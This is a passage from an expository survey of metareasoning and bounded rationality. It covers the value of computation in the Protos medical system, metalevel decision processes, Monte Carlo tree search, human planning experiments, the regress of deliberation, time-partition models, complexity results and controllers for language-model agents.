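If Protos could complete the calculation instantly, it would recommend against ventilation whenever the final probability was below 0.2, and the expected value of the decision would rise to 0.5625. Even a perfect answer is therefore worth only 0.0625, a sixteenth of the harm from unnecessary ventilation. If waiting for the answer would do more harm than that, acting now is better.

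The value of a partial calculation depends on how far ahead Protos looks. After 36 seconds, the gap between the bounds would be 0.2 and the midpoint would be between 0.2 and 0.4. The midpoint could not fall below the threshold of 0.2, so calculating for that long would have no expected benefit. After 72 seconds, the gap would be 0.1 and the midpoint could be as low as 0.15. If every possible midpoint is equally likely, the expected benefit is about 0.02. Continuing is therefore worthwhile if delay does very little harm, but a program that looks only 36 seconds ahead would stop.

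In *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty*, a 1991 conference paper later put online, Horvitz and Rutledge (2013) report similar failures in Protos itself. The estimated value of computing sometimes fell to zero and then became positive again. At other times it stayed positive for several steps while the expected value of the decision kept falling. They added versions that looked two or more steps ahead.

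They also explain how to measure the harm from delay. They ask a decision-maker to imagine an instant cure for an acute illness that carries some risk of immediate, painless death. The utility of ordinary treatment after a given delay depends on the risk at which the decision-maker would be indifferent between that treatment and the cure. If another second of delay raises this risk by one in a million, the harm from that second is one "micromort".

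In one example, a patient has very low blood pressure and a racing heart. The cause is either heart failure, which requires removing fluid, or a dangerously low volume of blood, which requires adding fluid. The wrong treatment could be fatal. With its default settings, Protos computed for 115 seconds before recommending treatment for heart failure. When the patient's blood pressure was even lower, Protos used a rate of decay eight times as high for the benefit of this treatment, and made the same recommendation after 30 seconds.

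Horvitz compared Protos's advice with the results of a complete calculation in two versions of a similar case. In the table, giving fluid immediately to a patient who needs it has a value of 1.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Time before Protos gave advice | 9 seconds | 89 seconds |
| Value of Protos's advice | 0.72 | 0.21 |
| Value of advice after a complete calculation | 0.66 | 0.18 |
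| Value of perfect advice with no delay | 0.72 | 0.23 |

In version 1, the complete calculation took 865 seconds and led to the same recommendation, so the whole advantage of 0.06 came from acting sooner. In version 2, Protos recommended giving fluid, but perfect, immediate advice would have been to treat heart failure. Stopping early led to a worse choice of treatment but was still better than waiting for the complete calculation.

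A simpler rule would have achieved most of this. It stops as soon as either bound crosses the threshold between the two treatments, because the best treatment is then certain. In version 1, Protos stopped at that same point. In version 2, Protos's advice was worth only 0.01 more than the simpler rule's.

Greater urgency could make Protos compute for longer. When Horvitz doubled the rate at which the benefit of treating heart failure declined in version 2, Protos computed for 113 seconds instead of 89. The faster decline also moved the threshold between the treatments, which changed the value of further computing.

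Horvitz deliberately exaggerated the stakes and the harm from delay in these cases, because his medical networks were too small to need such careful control under realistic conditions. Horvitz and Rutledge add that other methods could finish the calculation faster than the one Protos used. With one of those methods, an exact answer would have taken less than 865 seconds, so Protos's advantage over a complete calculation would have been smaller and might have disappeared.

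## Planning a whole sequence of computations

Protos sometimes stopped too soon because it estimated the value of each stretch of computing without accounting for what it might compute afterwards. A program can avoid this by planning its computations ahead, taking into account which ones would be worth doing after each possible result. Hay and colleagues formulated this as a metalevel decision problem and proved several theorems about its optimal solution.

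### States, computations and stopping

The problem is a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of making decisions in sequence. A decision-maker starts in some state and chooses an action, which brings a reward or a cost and leads to a new state with known probabilities. In the metalevel version:

- The state is the list of results from the agent's computations so far.
- The actions are the computations it could perform next, plus stopping.
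- Each computation costs c and adds its result to the list.
- Stopping ends the process and pays the estimated value of the object-level action that now looks best.

If μ(s) is that highest estimate in state s, the value of being in s is

V(s) = max { μ(s), max [ Σ P(e | s) × V(s + e) − c ] }

where the inner maximum runs over the available computations, the sum runs over the possible results e, and s + e is the list with e added. Hansen and Zilberstein's equation for monitoring an anytime algorithm has the same structure, but their program only decides whether to continue. Here the agent also decides what to compute.

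*Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) also describes two alternatives to a fixed penalty for each computation. In one, the agent has a budget and can compute without penalty until the budget runs out. In the other, the agent must prove that its answer is right and tries to do so with as little computation as possible. None of the three versions covers an agent that acts while it plans, such as Boddy and Dean's courier robot.

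### Looking several trials ahead

The myopic agent in the previous section never ran a trial of the uncertain option when the sure option was worth 0.7, even though two successes in a row would have raised the uncertain option's estimated value to 3/4.

Suppose the agent runs one trial, stops if it fails, and otherwise runs a second. Both trials succeed one time in three, in which case the agent gains 0.05 by switching to the uncertain option, so the average gain is about 0.0167. The plan takes 1.5 trials on average, so it is worthwhile if each trial lowers the agent's payoff by less than 0.0167 / 1.5, or about 0.011.

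Adding a third trial after two successes can improve the plan further. The uncertain option looks better at that point, but a failure would lower its estimate to 3/5, and the agent would return to the sure option. The third trial raises the average gain to 0.025 and the average number of trials to 1.83, so the plan is worthwhile at any cost per trial below about 0.0136. Longer plans do not raise this limit.

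The myopic policy never computes when the optimal policy would stop. If it performs a computation, then computing once and stopping is better than stopping now, so the optimal policy must compute too. The myopic policy can stop too early, as the example shows, but Hay and colleagues prove that if it would stop now and in every state the agent could reach from here, the optimal policy stops as well.

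### Limits on how much to compute

Perfect information is the most that any amount of computing could provide. An agent that computed for longer than this could justify would lose on average, so under the optimal policy

expected number of computations ≤ value of perfect information / c

In the example, an agent that knew the success rate would choose the uncertain option 30 per cent of the time and gain 0.15 on average when it did, so perfect information is worth 0.045. If each trial reduces the agent's payoff by 0.01, the optimal policy can run at most 4.5 trials on average, and it runs 1.83.

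When only one option is uncertain and its success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, there is also a limit on the actual number of trials. Each new trial moves the estimate less than the last. If λ is the value of the sure option, the expected benefit of one more trial after n trials is at most λ(1 − λ) / (n + 3). Once this falls to c, the myopic policy stops there and in every later state, so the optimal policy stops too. It therefore runs no more than

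λ(1 − λ)/c − 3

trials. Since λ(1 − λ) is never more than 1/4, the number is at most 1/(4c) − 3 for any sure option. With λ = 0.7 and c = 0.01 the limit is 18, although the best plan never needs more than three. The limit is still useful because it makes the problem finite. A computer can then find the optimal policy by working backward from the last possible trial, in a time proportional to 1/c².

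Other problems have no such limit. Suppose the sure option is worth 1/2 and the other option's success rate is equally likely to be 1/3 or 2/3. Each success doubles the odds of 2/3 and each failure halves them, so only the difference between successes and failures matters. If each trial lowers the final payoff by 0.006, the best policy is to continue until the numbers of successes and failures differ by two.

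One success and one failure cancel out, leaving the agent where it started. The chance of this in two trials is 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, not the 1/3 that Hay and colleagues give. This could repeat any number of times, although the chance shrinks rapidly. About one run in 130 takes at least 14 trials, which use up more utility in total than perfect information was worth at the start. Even then, the agent is right to continue, because it can't recover the utility it has lost and its prospects are as good as they were before the first trial.

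### Why options have no fixed score

A simple way to choose computations would be to score each option using only what the agent knows about it, then examine the option with the highest score. A rule of this kind is optimal for certain bandit problems, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. The mathematician John Gittins proved this for independent machines when the value of winnings falls by a constant factor with each play.

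Hay and colleagues show with a small example that this does not work for metalevel problems. Option X is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, and option Y is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75. The value of option Z is already known. The agent can learn the exact value of X or Y, but each value it learns subtracts 0.2 from its net result. The table gives the expected net result of each first step if the agent chooses as well as possible afterwards.

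| Value of Z | Stop at once | Examine X first | Examine Y first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.05 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.14 | 1.20 |

The better option to examine first changes between the rows, although X and Y themselves stay the same. When Z is worth 1, the agent has a good alternative if Y turns out to be bad, so examining Y is more useful. A score for Y that ignored Z could not reflect this.

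### The blinkered policy

The blinkered policy is a compromise between looking one step ahead and solving the whole problem. It requires each computation to give information about only one option. For each option, the agent finds the best plan of computations as though it could examine only that option from now on, treating the best of the other options as an alternative with a known value. It then performs the first computation in the most valuable plan and repeats the process.

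Unlike the myopic policy, it can account for the value of several trials in a row. In the 0.7 example it is optimal, because only one option is uncertain. With more uncertain options, it can fail to account for the benefit of examining two of them. Even then, its estimate of a computation's value is always at least as close to the true value as the myopic estimate. It remains practical with many options, because it solves a separate small problem for each.

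Hay and colleagues compared policies on problems with 25 uncertain options, across a wide range of penalties per trial. They scored each policy by how far its chosen option fell short of the best one, plus the total penalty for its trials. The blinkered policy did significantly better than all the others. The myopic policy stopped improving as the penalty per trial shrank, because it soon reached a point where no single trial could change its choice.

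### Simulated moves are not bets

Many game programs choose moves by Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out simulated games from the current position and builds a tree of the moves it has tried. The best-known method for choosing what to simulate is UCT, which Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári introduced in 2006. At each position in the tree, it picks the move with the highest value of

average result + C × √(2 ln N / n)

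where N is the number of simulations through that position, n is the number that tried the move, and C is a constant that the designer sets. The second term is a bonus for moves with few simulations.

UCT borrows this rule from bandit problems, but Hay and colleagues argue that choosing which moves to simulate is a different problem. A gambler loses money when a machine pays badly, and so has a reason to avoid machines that look poor. Simulating a bad move usually takes no more computing than simulating a good one, and a simulation is useful only if its result could change the final choice. Bandit rules therefore explore moves with low estimates too little. They also have no rule for stopping, since the gambler is supposed to play forever.

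Tuisov shows that simplifying the metalevel problem in stages leads to UCT. Under the ideal rule, a simulation's value depends on its effect on the move the program finally plays, including the effect of later simulations. The first simplification ignores those later simulations. The second replaces the effect on the final move with the effect on the choice at the current position in the tree, even if the program is unlikely to reach that position. The last replaces expected improvement with an optimistic estimate of each move's value.

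Favouring uncertain moves, or the computations that provide the most information, can miss the most useful computations. In an example of the kind Tuisov uses, one computation settles a fifty-fifty question on which a wrong guess loses 2 points. Another settles a question on which the obvious guess is wrong one time in ten, and a wrong guess loses 100 points. The first provides more than twice as much information (1 bit against 0.47), but it saves only 1 point on average, while the second saves 10.

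### Results in Go

Hay and colleagues tested the value of computation in Go, where UCT had been especially successful. They had no good model of what the program should believe before it simulated a move, so they used an upper limit on the value of each simulation. If the best move has won a fraction x₁ of its simulations, and another has won a fraction x of its n simulations, the value of simulating the second move again is at most

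2 × (1 − x₁)/n × exp(−1.37 × (x₁ − x)² × n)

For example, if the best move wins 60 per cent of the time and the second move 50 per cent, the limit is about 0.002 after 100 simulations of the second, but less than a billionth after 1,000. A similar formula covers further simulations of the best move. The program simulates the move with the highest limit and stops when every limit is below a set threshold. It saves unused simulations for later turns.

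The program used this rule only for the move it was about to play, and UCT for all later moves in the tree. Simulations at a later position are used to estimate its value rather than to choose a move, and Hay and colleagues had no better rule than UCT for that.

Hay and colleagues added the method to Pachi, a strong Go program, and played it against Pachi's own version of UCT on a 9×9 board. With 10,000 simulations per move, the modified program won 64 per cent of games. The advantage was greatest at intermediate budgets, as one would expect, since stopping early leads to bad moves when there are few simulations, and the saved simulations add little later when there are very many. They did not use Pachi's more powerful engines because those engines' extra features would have obscured the comparison.

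### Choices that come later

A computation can be useful even if it doesn't change the agent's next action. Sezener and Dayan (2020), in *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS*, illustrate this with two rooms, one containing two boxes of money and the other five. You choose a room and then open one box. The rooms are equally good if you have to pick the box blindly, but the one with five boxes is better if you can look inside them before choosing. For instance, if each box is equally likely to hold any amount from 0 to 100 euros, a blind choice is worth 50 euros on average in either room. Looking first raises the average to about 67 euros in the room with two boxes and about 83 in the room with five.

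Sezener and Dayan call an estimate a static value if it assumes that the agent will do no further computation before its later choices, and a dynamic value if it assumes that the agent will have resolved all its uncertainty by then. The true value under any finite amount of later computation lies between the two.

They use both to choose simulations. The usual formula values a simulation only if it might change the first move, such as the choice of room. Theirs also counts improvements to later choices, such as finding a better box in a room you were going to enter anyway, so their method keeps searching where the usual formula would stop.

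They tested the static version on artificial trees with 128 possible endings and no more than 128 simulations. It did better than every other method when the values of the endings were related, partly because it was the only method that could use these relationships. When the values were unrelated, it tied with Bayes UCT. In a small version of peg solitaire, the static version was best with few simulations, and the dynamic version did as well as the best competing method with many.

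These comparisons were based on the number of simulations, not running time. Sezener and Dayan acknowledge that their calculations can require a lot of computation, and that they may be worthwhile only when each simulation does too.

The method also needs a good model of how uncertain the agent's estimates are. *A Bayesian Approach to Online Planning* (Greshler, Ben Eli and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two moves with estimated values of 20 and 15. UCT will mostly explore the first. But if the first estimate is accurate to within 2 points and the second only to within 10, the second move should be explored much more.

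Greshler and colleagues used computer-generated mazes to test search methods that rely on such margins of error. A neural network estimated the value of each move. When the researchers supplied the network's true errors, these methods clearly outperformed standard tree search on mazes the network had not seen in training. One method still did so when the supplied errors were wrong by up to 20 per cent. When the network had to estimate its own errors, the advantage disappeared.

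### Learning what to compute

A program can learn from experience which computations tend to help, instead of calculating the value of each one. Hay's doctoral thesis, *Principles of Metalevel Control*, applied reinforcement learning to Monte Carlo tree search. The learned policy chooses the next computation based on the current state of the search tree. It started out identical to UCT, and after training it beat UCT at the board game Hex when the number of computations was fairly small.

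Agents can also learn when to plan. *When to Plan* (2026) describes agents that choose between a fast, reactive controller and a slower planner, and are penalized for the time each one takes. Because they choose repeatedly during a task, they can learn to plan at some points and react at others.

People may learn to plan in a similar way. *Individual differences in the cognitive mechanisms of planning strategy discovery* (2025) describes the hypothesis that the brain uses reinforcement learning to find approximate solutions to metalevel problems, because they are usually too hard to solve exactly. Under this hypothesis, the actions are mental operations instead of physical ones.

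### How people plan

Psychologists apply the same theory to human thought in an approach called resource-rational analysis. Oh and Gobet (2025) explain in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* that this approach judges a way of thinking by how well it balances the quality of decisions against the effort of reaching them. Researchers have used it to study planning, choosing mental strategies, and deciding when to give up trying to remember something.

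One prediction is that people should think longer when thinking helps more. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues tested this on more than 12 million online chess games in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (2025). They measured the benefit of computation in each position as how much better a chess engine's move was after a much deeper search than after a very shallow one. Players spent more time on positions where the benefit was greater, and the relationship was closer for stronger players. Players need not have calculated the benefit themselves, since experience can teach them which positions deserve attention.

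The time a player takes doesn't reveal which moves they considered. In four online experiments, psychologists made planning visible by requiring a mouse click for each step. In the first, participants guided a cartoon spider across a web in three moves and won or lost points at each place it visited. Each place held −10, −5, 5 or 10 points with equal probability, hidden until participants clicked on it. After each click, they had to wait three seconds before clicking again. They could reveal only places next to the start or next to one they had already revealed, and they could stop clicking and move the spider at any time.

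The task was small enough for the researchers to calculate the optimal metalevel policy for any cost per click. They compared it with the myopic policy and with 48 combinations of rules of thumb, such as stopping at a path that is good enough or abandoning one that starts badly. They fitted each model to some of a participant's rounds and tested how well it predicted the rest.

On average, the 95 participants scored 0.92 points per round less than the best possible score for the number of clicks they made, and 4.94 points more than random clicking would have earned. The optimal policy usually examined the path that looked best so far, and participants did so 82 per cent of the time. The optimal policy was the best model for 45 participants, and versions of the simple rule "examine the best-looking path next" were best for 41. That rule is nearly optimal in this task, so the first experiment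 could not distinguish it very well from the optimal policy.

The second experiment separated them by changing where large gains and losses could occur. Participants chose among four paths of five steps each. For one group, large gains and losses could occur only at the first step, so it was best to check the start of each path before going further. For another, they could occur only at the last step, so it was best to follow a path to its end. For a third, they could occur anywhere. Each group tended to search in the order that suited its task, and no single rule of thumb explained all three. The myopic policy was generally bad both at earning points and at predicting what people did.

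In the third experiment, participants could click on any place from the start. When the amounts grew larger towards the end of the web, people tended to look at the final places first, as the optimal policy did. But when the amounts were similar everywhere, they preferred to work forwards. For 92 per cent of their clicks, they had already revealed the preceding place, compared with 76 per cent for the optimal policy. This habit barely affected the scores they could achieve.

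The same habit appeared in the fourth experiment, in which participants planned a road trip and looked up hotel prices by typing the names of cities. They departed from forward order in only 7 per cent of their searches, and did so more often when it was more useful. When deciding whether to stop, participants in the first experiment also gave less weight than was optimal to how far the best path was ahead of the second best.

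Across the four experiments, the optimal model explained behaviour better than the rules of thumb in seven of eight versions of the tasks. However, the researchers fitted the model's cost per click to each participant, so a good fit shows that people chose their clicks well given how much they were willing to click, but not that they clicked the right amount. Planning in one's head also requires remembering what one has found, whereas the screen kept every revealed number in view.

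## The cost of deciding how long to think

An agent that spends time reasoning about its own reasoning has less time for the task. Hansen and Zilberstein's programs account for this when checking an answer is slow, but most of the other methods treat the choice of what to compute as if it took no time. If it does take time, the agent should presumably decide how much effort to put into that choice, then how much effort to put into that decision, and so on without end.

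In *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, the philosopher Thorstad (2022) describes this regress as a growing series of decision problems. Suppose you are deciding how much to save for retirement this year. In the simplest description, your options are sums of money. But you could also think before you choose, so a fuller description includes ways of thinking about savings. You could compare those ways of thinking first, so a still fuller description includes methods for comparing them. Each description leaves out the ways of deciding among the options it includes.

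It may therefore be unclear which problem you face, or whether it has a solution. Thorstad adds that each level takes more effort to solve than the one below, while the benefits soon shrink. The fuller descriptions of the problem seem less and less suited to someone with limited time.

### Ways to stop the regress

In 1983, the philosopher Jon Elster argued that at some level the agent should stop deliberating and do something satisfactory. Most working systems stop after one level. Protos, for instance, estimated the value of more computing but not the value of making that estimate.

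Thorstad agrees that agents must at some point act without further thought, but objects that satisficing doesn't explain why this is rational, since an action taken without further thought may not be satisfactory. Satisficing also leaves agents with choices, such as where to set the aspiration level and which options to look at first, and people often deliberate about these too.

A better reason to stop adding levels is that each one has less to gain than the last. A second metalevel can recover at most what the first one loses by choosing computations badly. If a quick rule already achieves 95 per cent of the possible improvement, a supervisor for that rule can add at most the other 5 per cent, and its running time comes out of the same budget. Someone still has to measure how much the quick rule loses, but this can be done before the agent is in use.

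Some economists have tried to model every level of deciding how to decide. In Barton Lipman's 1991 model, the series of problems converges on a limit that contains every option at every level, and the agent takes the best option there. Reaching the limit typically takes an uncountably infinite number of steps, which makes it an odd model of an agent short of time. In 2000, Philippe Mongin found a solution only for agents who ignore evidence, because their deliberation leads to the same action whatever the state of the world.

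Russell and Subramanian move the problem from the agent to its designer. Under bounded optimality, the designer has to justify only the program as a whole, so the agent can follow a crude rule, such as spending three minutes on every chess move, without evaluating that rule.

The designer must still decide how long to look for a good program, so the regress remains. But designers usually have more time than their programs do, and one answer serves many decisions. If an hour of tuning saves a hundredth of a second per decision, the time saved equals the time spent after 360,000 decisions. Tuning in advance helps much less if the agent will make only a few decisions or meets situations the designer did not foresee.

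### "Rational irrationality"

The economist Frank Knight wrote in 1921 that when deliberation isn't worth the time and effort, "the rational thing to do is to be irrational". Thorstad illustrates the puzzle with someone who needs a hotel for a conference. She books the first one she finds that costs less than $150, is within five miles, has at least three stars and serves breakfast. This is a sensible way to choose, but it may lead her to reject an excellent $100 hotel because it is six miles away, and then book a barely acceptable one at the top of her price range. If she saw both, she would probably change her mind.

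Herbert Simon held that behaviour is rational in the relevant sense when it results from appropriate deliberation, which would make her booking rational. Thorstad thinks this hides an important difference between the rationality of a policy and the rationality of the answers it produces, and illustrates it with a well-known puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Trusting quick guesses is often a good policy because checking them all would take too long, but it lets some bad guesses through. On Simon's view, the wrong answer is rational if the policy behind it is, whereas Thorstad wants to call only the policy rational.

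In his own view, which he calls level separation, we should judge actions, ways of deliberating and ways of controlling deliberation separately, each by whether a better option was available. The effort of searching matters when comparing ways to choose a hotel, but not when comparing the hotels themselves. The traveller therefore deliberated rationally but booked irrationally, which is not a paradox. Level separation also makes the regress less threatening, since nobody has to solve the problems at every level together. People may face only the first few levels, because they can't respond to considerations at higher ones. If they did face a twelfth level, the rational choice there might be to do nothing.

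This resolves the paradox, but it doesn't settle how an agent should divide its time. The levels are not fully separate in practice, because time spent choosing how to deliberate reduces the time left for deliberating.

### Improving a method or running it

Horvitz and Breese, in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (2021), a 1990 technical report later put online, study that division directly. They split the total time t into three parts:

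t = tₑ + tₘ + tₘₘ

Here tₑ is the time spent running a method, tₘ is the time spent improving it beforehand, and tₘₘ is the time spent deciding how to divide time between the two. In some simple models a formula gives the best division, so tₘₘ is negligible.

In one of these models, running the method gives an answer of quality 1 − exp(−k × tₑ), and each second of improvement raises the rate k by a fixed amount l:

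k = k₀ + l × tₘ

Suppose the agent wants to reach quality f as soon as possible. It needs to run the method for −ln(1 − f) / k seconds, so the total time is

tₘ − ln(1 − f) / (k₀ + l × tₘ)

This is shortest when its slope is zero, which means that

(k₀ + l × tₘ)² = −l × ln(1 − f)

tₘ = (√(−l × ln(1 − f)) − k₀) / l

If the result is negative, the agent should run the method as it is.

For example, let k₀ = 0.1 and l = 0.02. Reaching a quality of 0.9 with the original method takes 23 seconds. The best plan is to improve the method for 5.7 seconds and run it for 10.7, a total of about 16.5 seconds. But for any target below about 0.39, improving the method takes more time than it saves.

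The same model covers a fixed total time T. The agent then wants (k₀ + l × tₘ) × (T − tₘ) to be as large as possible, so

tₘ = (T − k₀/l) / 2

With these numbers, k₀/l is 5 seconds. The agent should spend no time on improvement if it has 5 seconds or less. Otherwise, it should spend half of any time it has beyond 5 seconds. The table compares this policy with two cruder ones.

| Total time | Best time for improvement | Quality with no improvement | Quality with the best split | Quality with an equal split |
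|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 0 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| 10 seconds | 2.5 seconds | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| 20 seconds | 7.5 seconds | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

When time is short, an agent that always spends half of it on improvement does worse than one that spends none, but it does much better when time is plentiful.

A program that can improve its method may also have reason to run for longer. In one of Horvitz and Breese's examples, a program with k = 0.1 that loses 0.04 in value per second should run for 9.16 seconds. If it could also raise k by 0.02 for each second spent on improvement, it should run for about 12 seconds in total, including 3.5 seconds of improvement.

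Real methods don't improve at a steady rate, and someone has to estimate that rate. Breese and Horvitz (1990), in *Ideal Reformulation of Belief Networks*, apply the idea to calculating probabilities in a network of related variables. Their system first groups the variables. A better grouping makes the calculation faster but takes longer to find, so the system chooses how long to search based on the time both steps take and the value lost to delay.

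### How hard metareasoning can be

Choosing a single number, such as tₘ, is among the easiest metareasoning problems. In *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, Conitzer and Sandholm (2003) prove that three common kinds are much harder.

Sometimes computing time must be divided among several problems. In one example, a newspaper can save money by improving its delivery routes in three cities before the trucks leave. With five hours of computing, it can save at most 2.5 units, for instance by spending three hours on one city and two on another. With six hours, it can save 4 units by spending all six on the third city. The extra hour changes the whole plan because the third city's routes improve a great deal in the sixth hour.

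Conitzer and Sandholm prove that this problem is NP-complete even when the newspaper can predict every saving perfectly. As with Shperberg and colleagues' expiring plans, the difficulty comes from profiles without diminishing returns. The result matters less in practice, because five hours is only 300 one-minute slices, and dynamic programming can easily find the best way to divide them among three cities.

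Another hard problem is deciding which options to investigate. For example, a robot can dig at one of three sites, which may hold gold, silver and copper respectively, and it has time for two tests. It should test for silver first. If it finds silver, it should test for gold next, since copper is worth less than the silver it already has. Otherwise it should test for copper, which is much more likely to be there than gold. Choosing the first test is NP-hard in general, even if a single test reveals the value of each option.

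Choosing tests to identify a situation is the hardest of the three. For example, a robot reaches a gap that is equally likely to be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. Going down a staircase is worth 2, jumping over a hole is worth 1, and walking away is worth 0, but a mistake would destroy the robot. It can check whether it is inside a building, drop an object and listen for it to land, or try to walk around the gap.

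If the robot has time for only one test, it should check whether it is in a building, because no other test can settle the question alone. If it has time for two, it should drop the object first and use the result to choose the second test. This plan has an expected value of 5/12, compared with 1/3 for starting with either of the other tests. A myopic policy would do worse because it would start with the best single test, the building check. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that the general problem is PSPACE-hard, which most computer scientists believe makes it harder than NP-complete problems.

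These proofs concern the worst case, and Conitzer and Sandholm do not intend them as an argument against metareasoning. Approximate methods and exact methods for special cases may still work well.

### The metareasoning gap

An agent that plans while it acts also faces the problem that the world may change during planning. A drone, for example, must either use power to hover or drift while it plans. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, Kolobov and colleagues, 2015) models such an agent as choosing at every step between planning more and taking the action its current plan specifies. The best choice depends on both the state of the world and the state of the planner.

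They prove that solving this problem exactly takes at most polynomially longer than running the planner to completion, but they still call exact metareasoning "utterly impractical". It would take appreciably longer than the planning it is supposed to control, so the agent would have to decide how to divide its time between the two, and the regress would start again. Just setting up the problem may require running the planner to completion, which would leave no planning to control. The proof also assumes that the agent knows in advance how the planner will progress.

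Lin and colleagues therefore use a single level of metareasoning that takes little computation. Their planner keeps an upper limit on the expected cost of each action, which falls as planning continues. The metareasoner assumes that another round of planning will lower each limit by no more than the last round did. It then estimates whether that round would lead to a better action, as though no more planning could follow. The time this takes grows only linearly with the number of possible actions.

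The metareasoning gap measures how much an agent could gain from metareasoning. It is the expected cost of reaching the goal with the agent's initial rule of thumb, divided by the expected cost with optimal metareasoning. A gap of 1 means there is nothing to gain. Calculating the second cost is infeasible, but replacing it with the cost of following a perfect plan that took no time to make gives an upper limit on the gap.

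They tested the metareasoner on a simulated grid of 100 by 100 cells, where winds push the agent around.

| Setting | Cost with initial rule | Cost with perfect plan | Upper limit on gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent stays still while planning (tests varying the cost of thinking) | 1,089 | 103.9 | 10.5 |
| Agent stays still while planning (tests varying the cost of acting) | 767.3 | 68.1 | 11.3 |
| Thinking and acting are very costly at the start | 979 | 113.5 | 8.6 |
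| Wind moves the agent while it plans | 251.4 | 66 | 3.8 |
| The same, with an extra helpful wind | 119.4 | 66 | 1.8 |

When the agent stayed still while planning, the metareasoner beat every simpler policy at every setting, including policies that planned for a fixed number of rounds or with a fixed probability. Those policies needed different settings for different costs, while the metareasoner needed no tuning. It also did well when the starting position had a high cost, because it moved somewhere with a lower cost before doing most of its planning.

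The metareasoner gained little when the wind moved it during planning. The best policy there was to plan very briefly, since most winds blew away from the goal. The metareasoner sometimes drifted into an unfamiliar cell, where it had no record of the planner's recent progress and had to plan again, which let the wind carry it further. Adding a wind along the top of the grid gave it a way to recover, and it then did much better, even though the limit on the gap at the start fell from 3.8 to 1.8. The gap at the start is therefore an imperfect guide to how useful metareasoning will be.

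Lin and colleagues also tried predicting several rounds of planning ahead, but this made performance worse because prediction errors accumulated. Looking further ahead had helped in Svegliato and colleagues' tests, but their program only had to predict the quality of a single answer.

### A controller that shares its budget

Language-model agents can make hundreds of model calls on one task, many of them to decide what to do next. In *Thinking Before Thinking*, Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) tested whether such agents do better with a separate controller. The controller repeats a four-stage cycle to manage the workers that do the task.

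1. It assesses the workers' latest results and updates a short summary of progress.
2. It proposes several next steps. At this stage it does not see how much of the budget is left, so that it will not dismiss expensive ideas too early.
3. It evaluates the proposals against the remaining budget and picks one.
4. It dispatches the work, with instructions and a selection of earlier results, or stops and submits an answer.

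The third stage relies on a language model's judgement, not a calculation of the value of computation. Each stage may take several calls, which all count towards the same budget as the workers' calls.

Dahal and his colleagues at Meta compared this system with "direct control", which uses the same workers but makes each decision in a single call that includes the full history of the run. Both had a budget of 1,200 calls per problem on ProgramBench, where agents rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy they can run but not read. The budget was 100 calls on the other three benchmarks, which test mathematical proofs, visual puzzles and long chains of reasoning. The table gives percentage scores, with direct control first and the separate controller second.

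| Benchmark | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO ProofBench-Advanced | 82.7 / 91.3 | 93.3 / 94.6 | 78.0 / 80.2 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 77.5 / 84.2 | 75.8 / 79.2 | 77.5 / 80.0 |
| LongCoT-mini | 53.5 / 62.7 | 64.7 / 65.1 | 65.3 / 66.5 |
| ProgramBench | 46.9 / 48.7 | 63.7 / 71.5 | 65.3 / 67.2 |

The separate controller scored higher in all 12 comparisons. Some differences are tiny, such as 0.4 points for GPT-5.5 on LongCoT-mini, or about two problems out of 507. But if the systems were equally good and the comparisons independent, one of them would win all 12 only about once in 2,000 times, though the comparisons are not fully independent because the three models worked on the same problems.

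With a smaller budget, the controller could lower scores. On ProgramBench with 400 calls, Opus 4.8 scored 56.6 per cent with the separate controller and 62.7 per cent with direct control. GPT-5.5 scored 64.1 per cent with the controller, slightly less than with direct control. The same pattern appears in the partition model, where an agent that always spends a large share of its time on metareasoning does worse as a result when its total time is short.

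The two systems also used different shares of their budgets. With the largest budget on ProgramBench, the separate controller used between 89 and 101 per cent of its allowed calls, depending on the model (it could slightly exceed the limit because workers were allowed to finish). Direct control with GPT-5.5 used about 18 per cent, so the controller's 7.8-point advantage there came with several times as many calls.

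More calls alone would probably not have closed the gap. When the budget for Opus 4.8 rose from 400 to 1,200 calls, direct control used roughly twice as many (768, up from 376), but its score rose only from 62.7 to 65.3 per cent. The separate controller's score rose by more than 10 points. Its main advantage seems to be that it makes good use of a large budget.

It is less clear which part of the design produced the improvement. Direct control requires reading a history that exceeded a million characters in the longest proof runs, while the separate controller's summary contained thousands or tens of thousands. Dahal and colleagues did not test the summary without the four stages, so the shorter history might account for much of the improvement. They also counted calls rather than tokens or running time, and one call can take far more computation than another.

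On the chess problems in LongCoT-mini, the separate controller did worse than direct control. In a preliminary look at some of those runs, the controller seemed to have kept reconsidering answers that were already correct.

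## Bounded optimality: the best program for a given machine

A program is boundedly optimal if it is the best program that its machine can run. Russell and Subramanian formally defined this idea and proved which programs satisfy the definition for a simple kind of agent.

### The definition

At each moment an agent receives a percept, such as a camera image, and performs an action, which may be to do nothing. An agent function f assigns an action to every possible history of percepts. It specifies what the agent does and when, but not how the agent computes its actions.

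An environment E has a starting state, a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the agent's action, and a rule that gives what the agent perceives in each state. Placing an agent function in an environment therefore produces a history of states. A utility function U scores whole histories, so the value of f in E is

V(f, E) = U(history that f produces in E)

The utility function defines the designer's problem, and the agent need not contain any representation of it.

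A machine M can run a finite set of programs. In each time step it executes a limited number of instructions, updates the program's memory and outputs an action. If the program has not reached a decision by the end of the step, the action may be to do nothing. Every program l on M produces an agent function. Russell and Subramanian call an agent function feasible if at least one program on M produces it, and many agent functions are not feasible. Feasibility is much stricter than computability, which requires only that some program eventually finds the right output.

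The two standards differ only in what the designer may choose from:

- A perfectly rational agent has the agent function with the highest V(f, E) of all agent functions.
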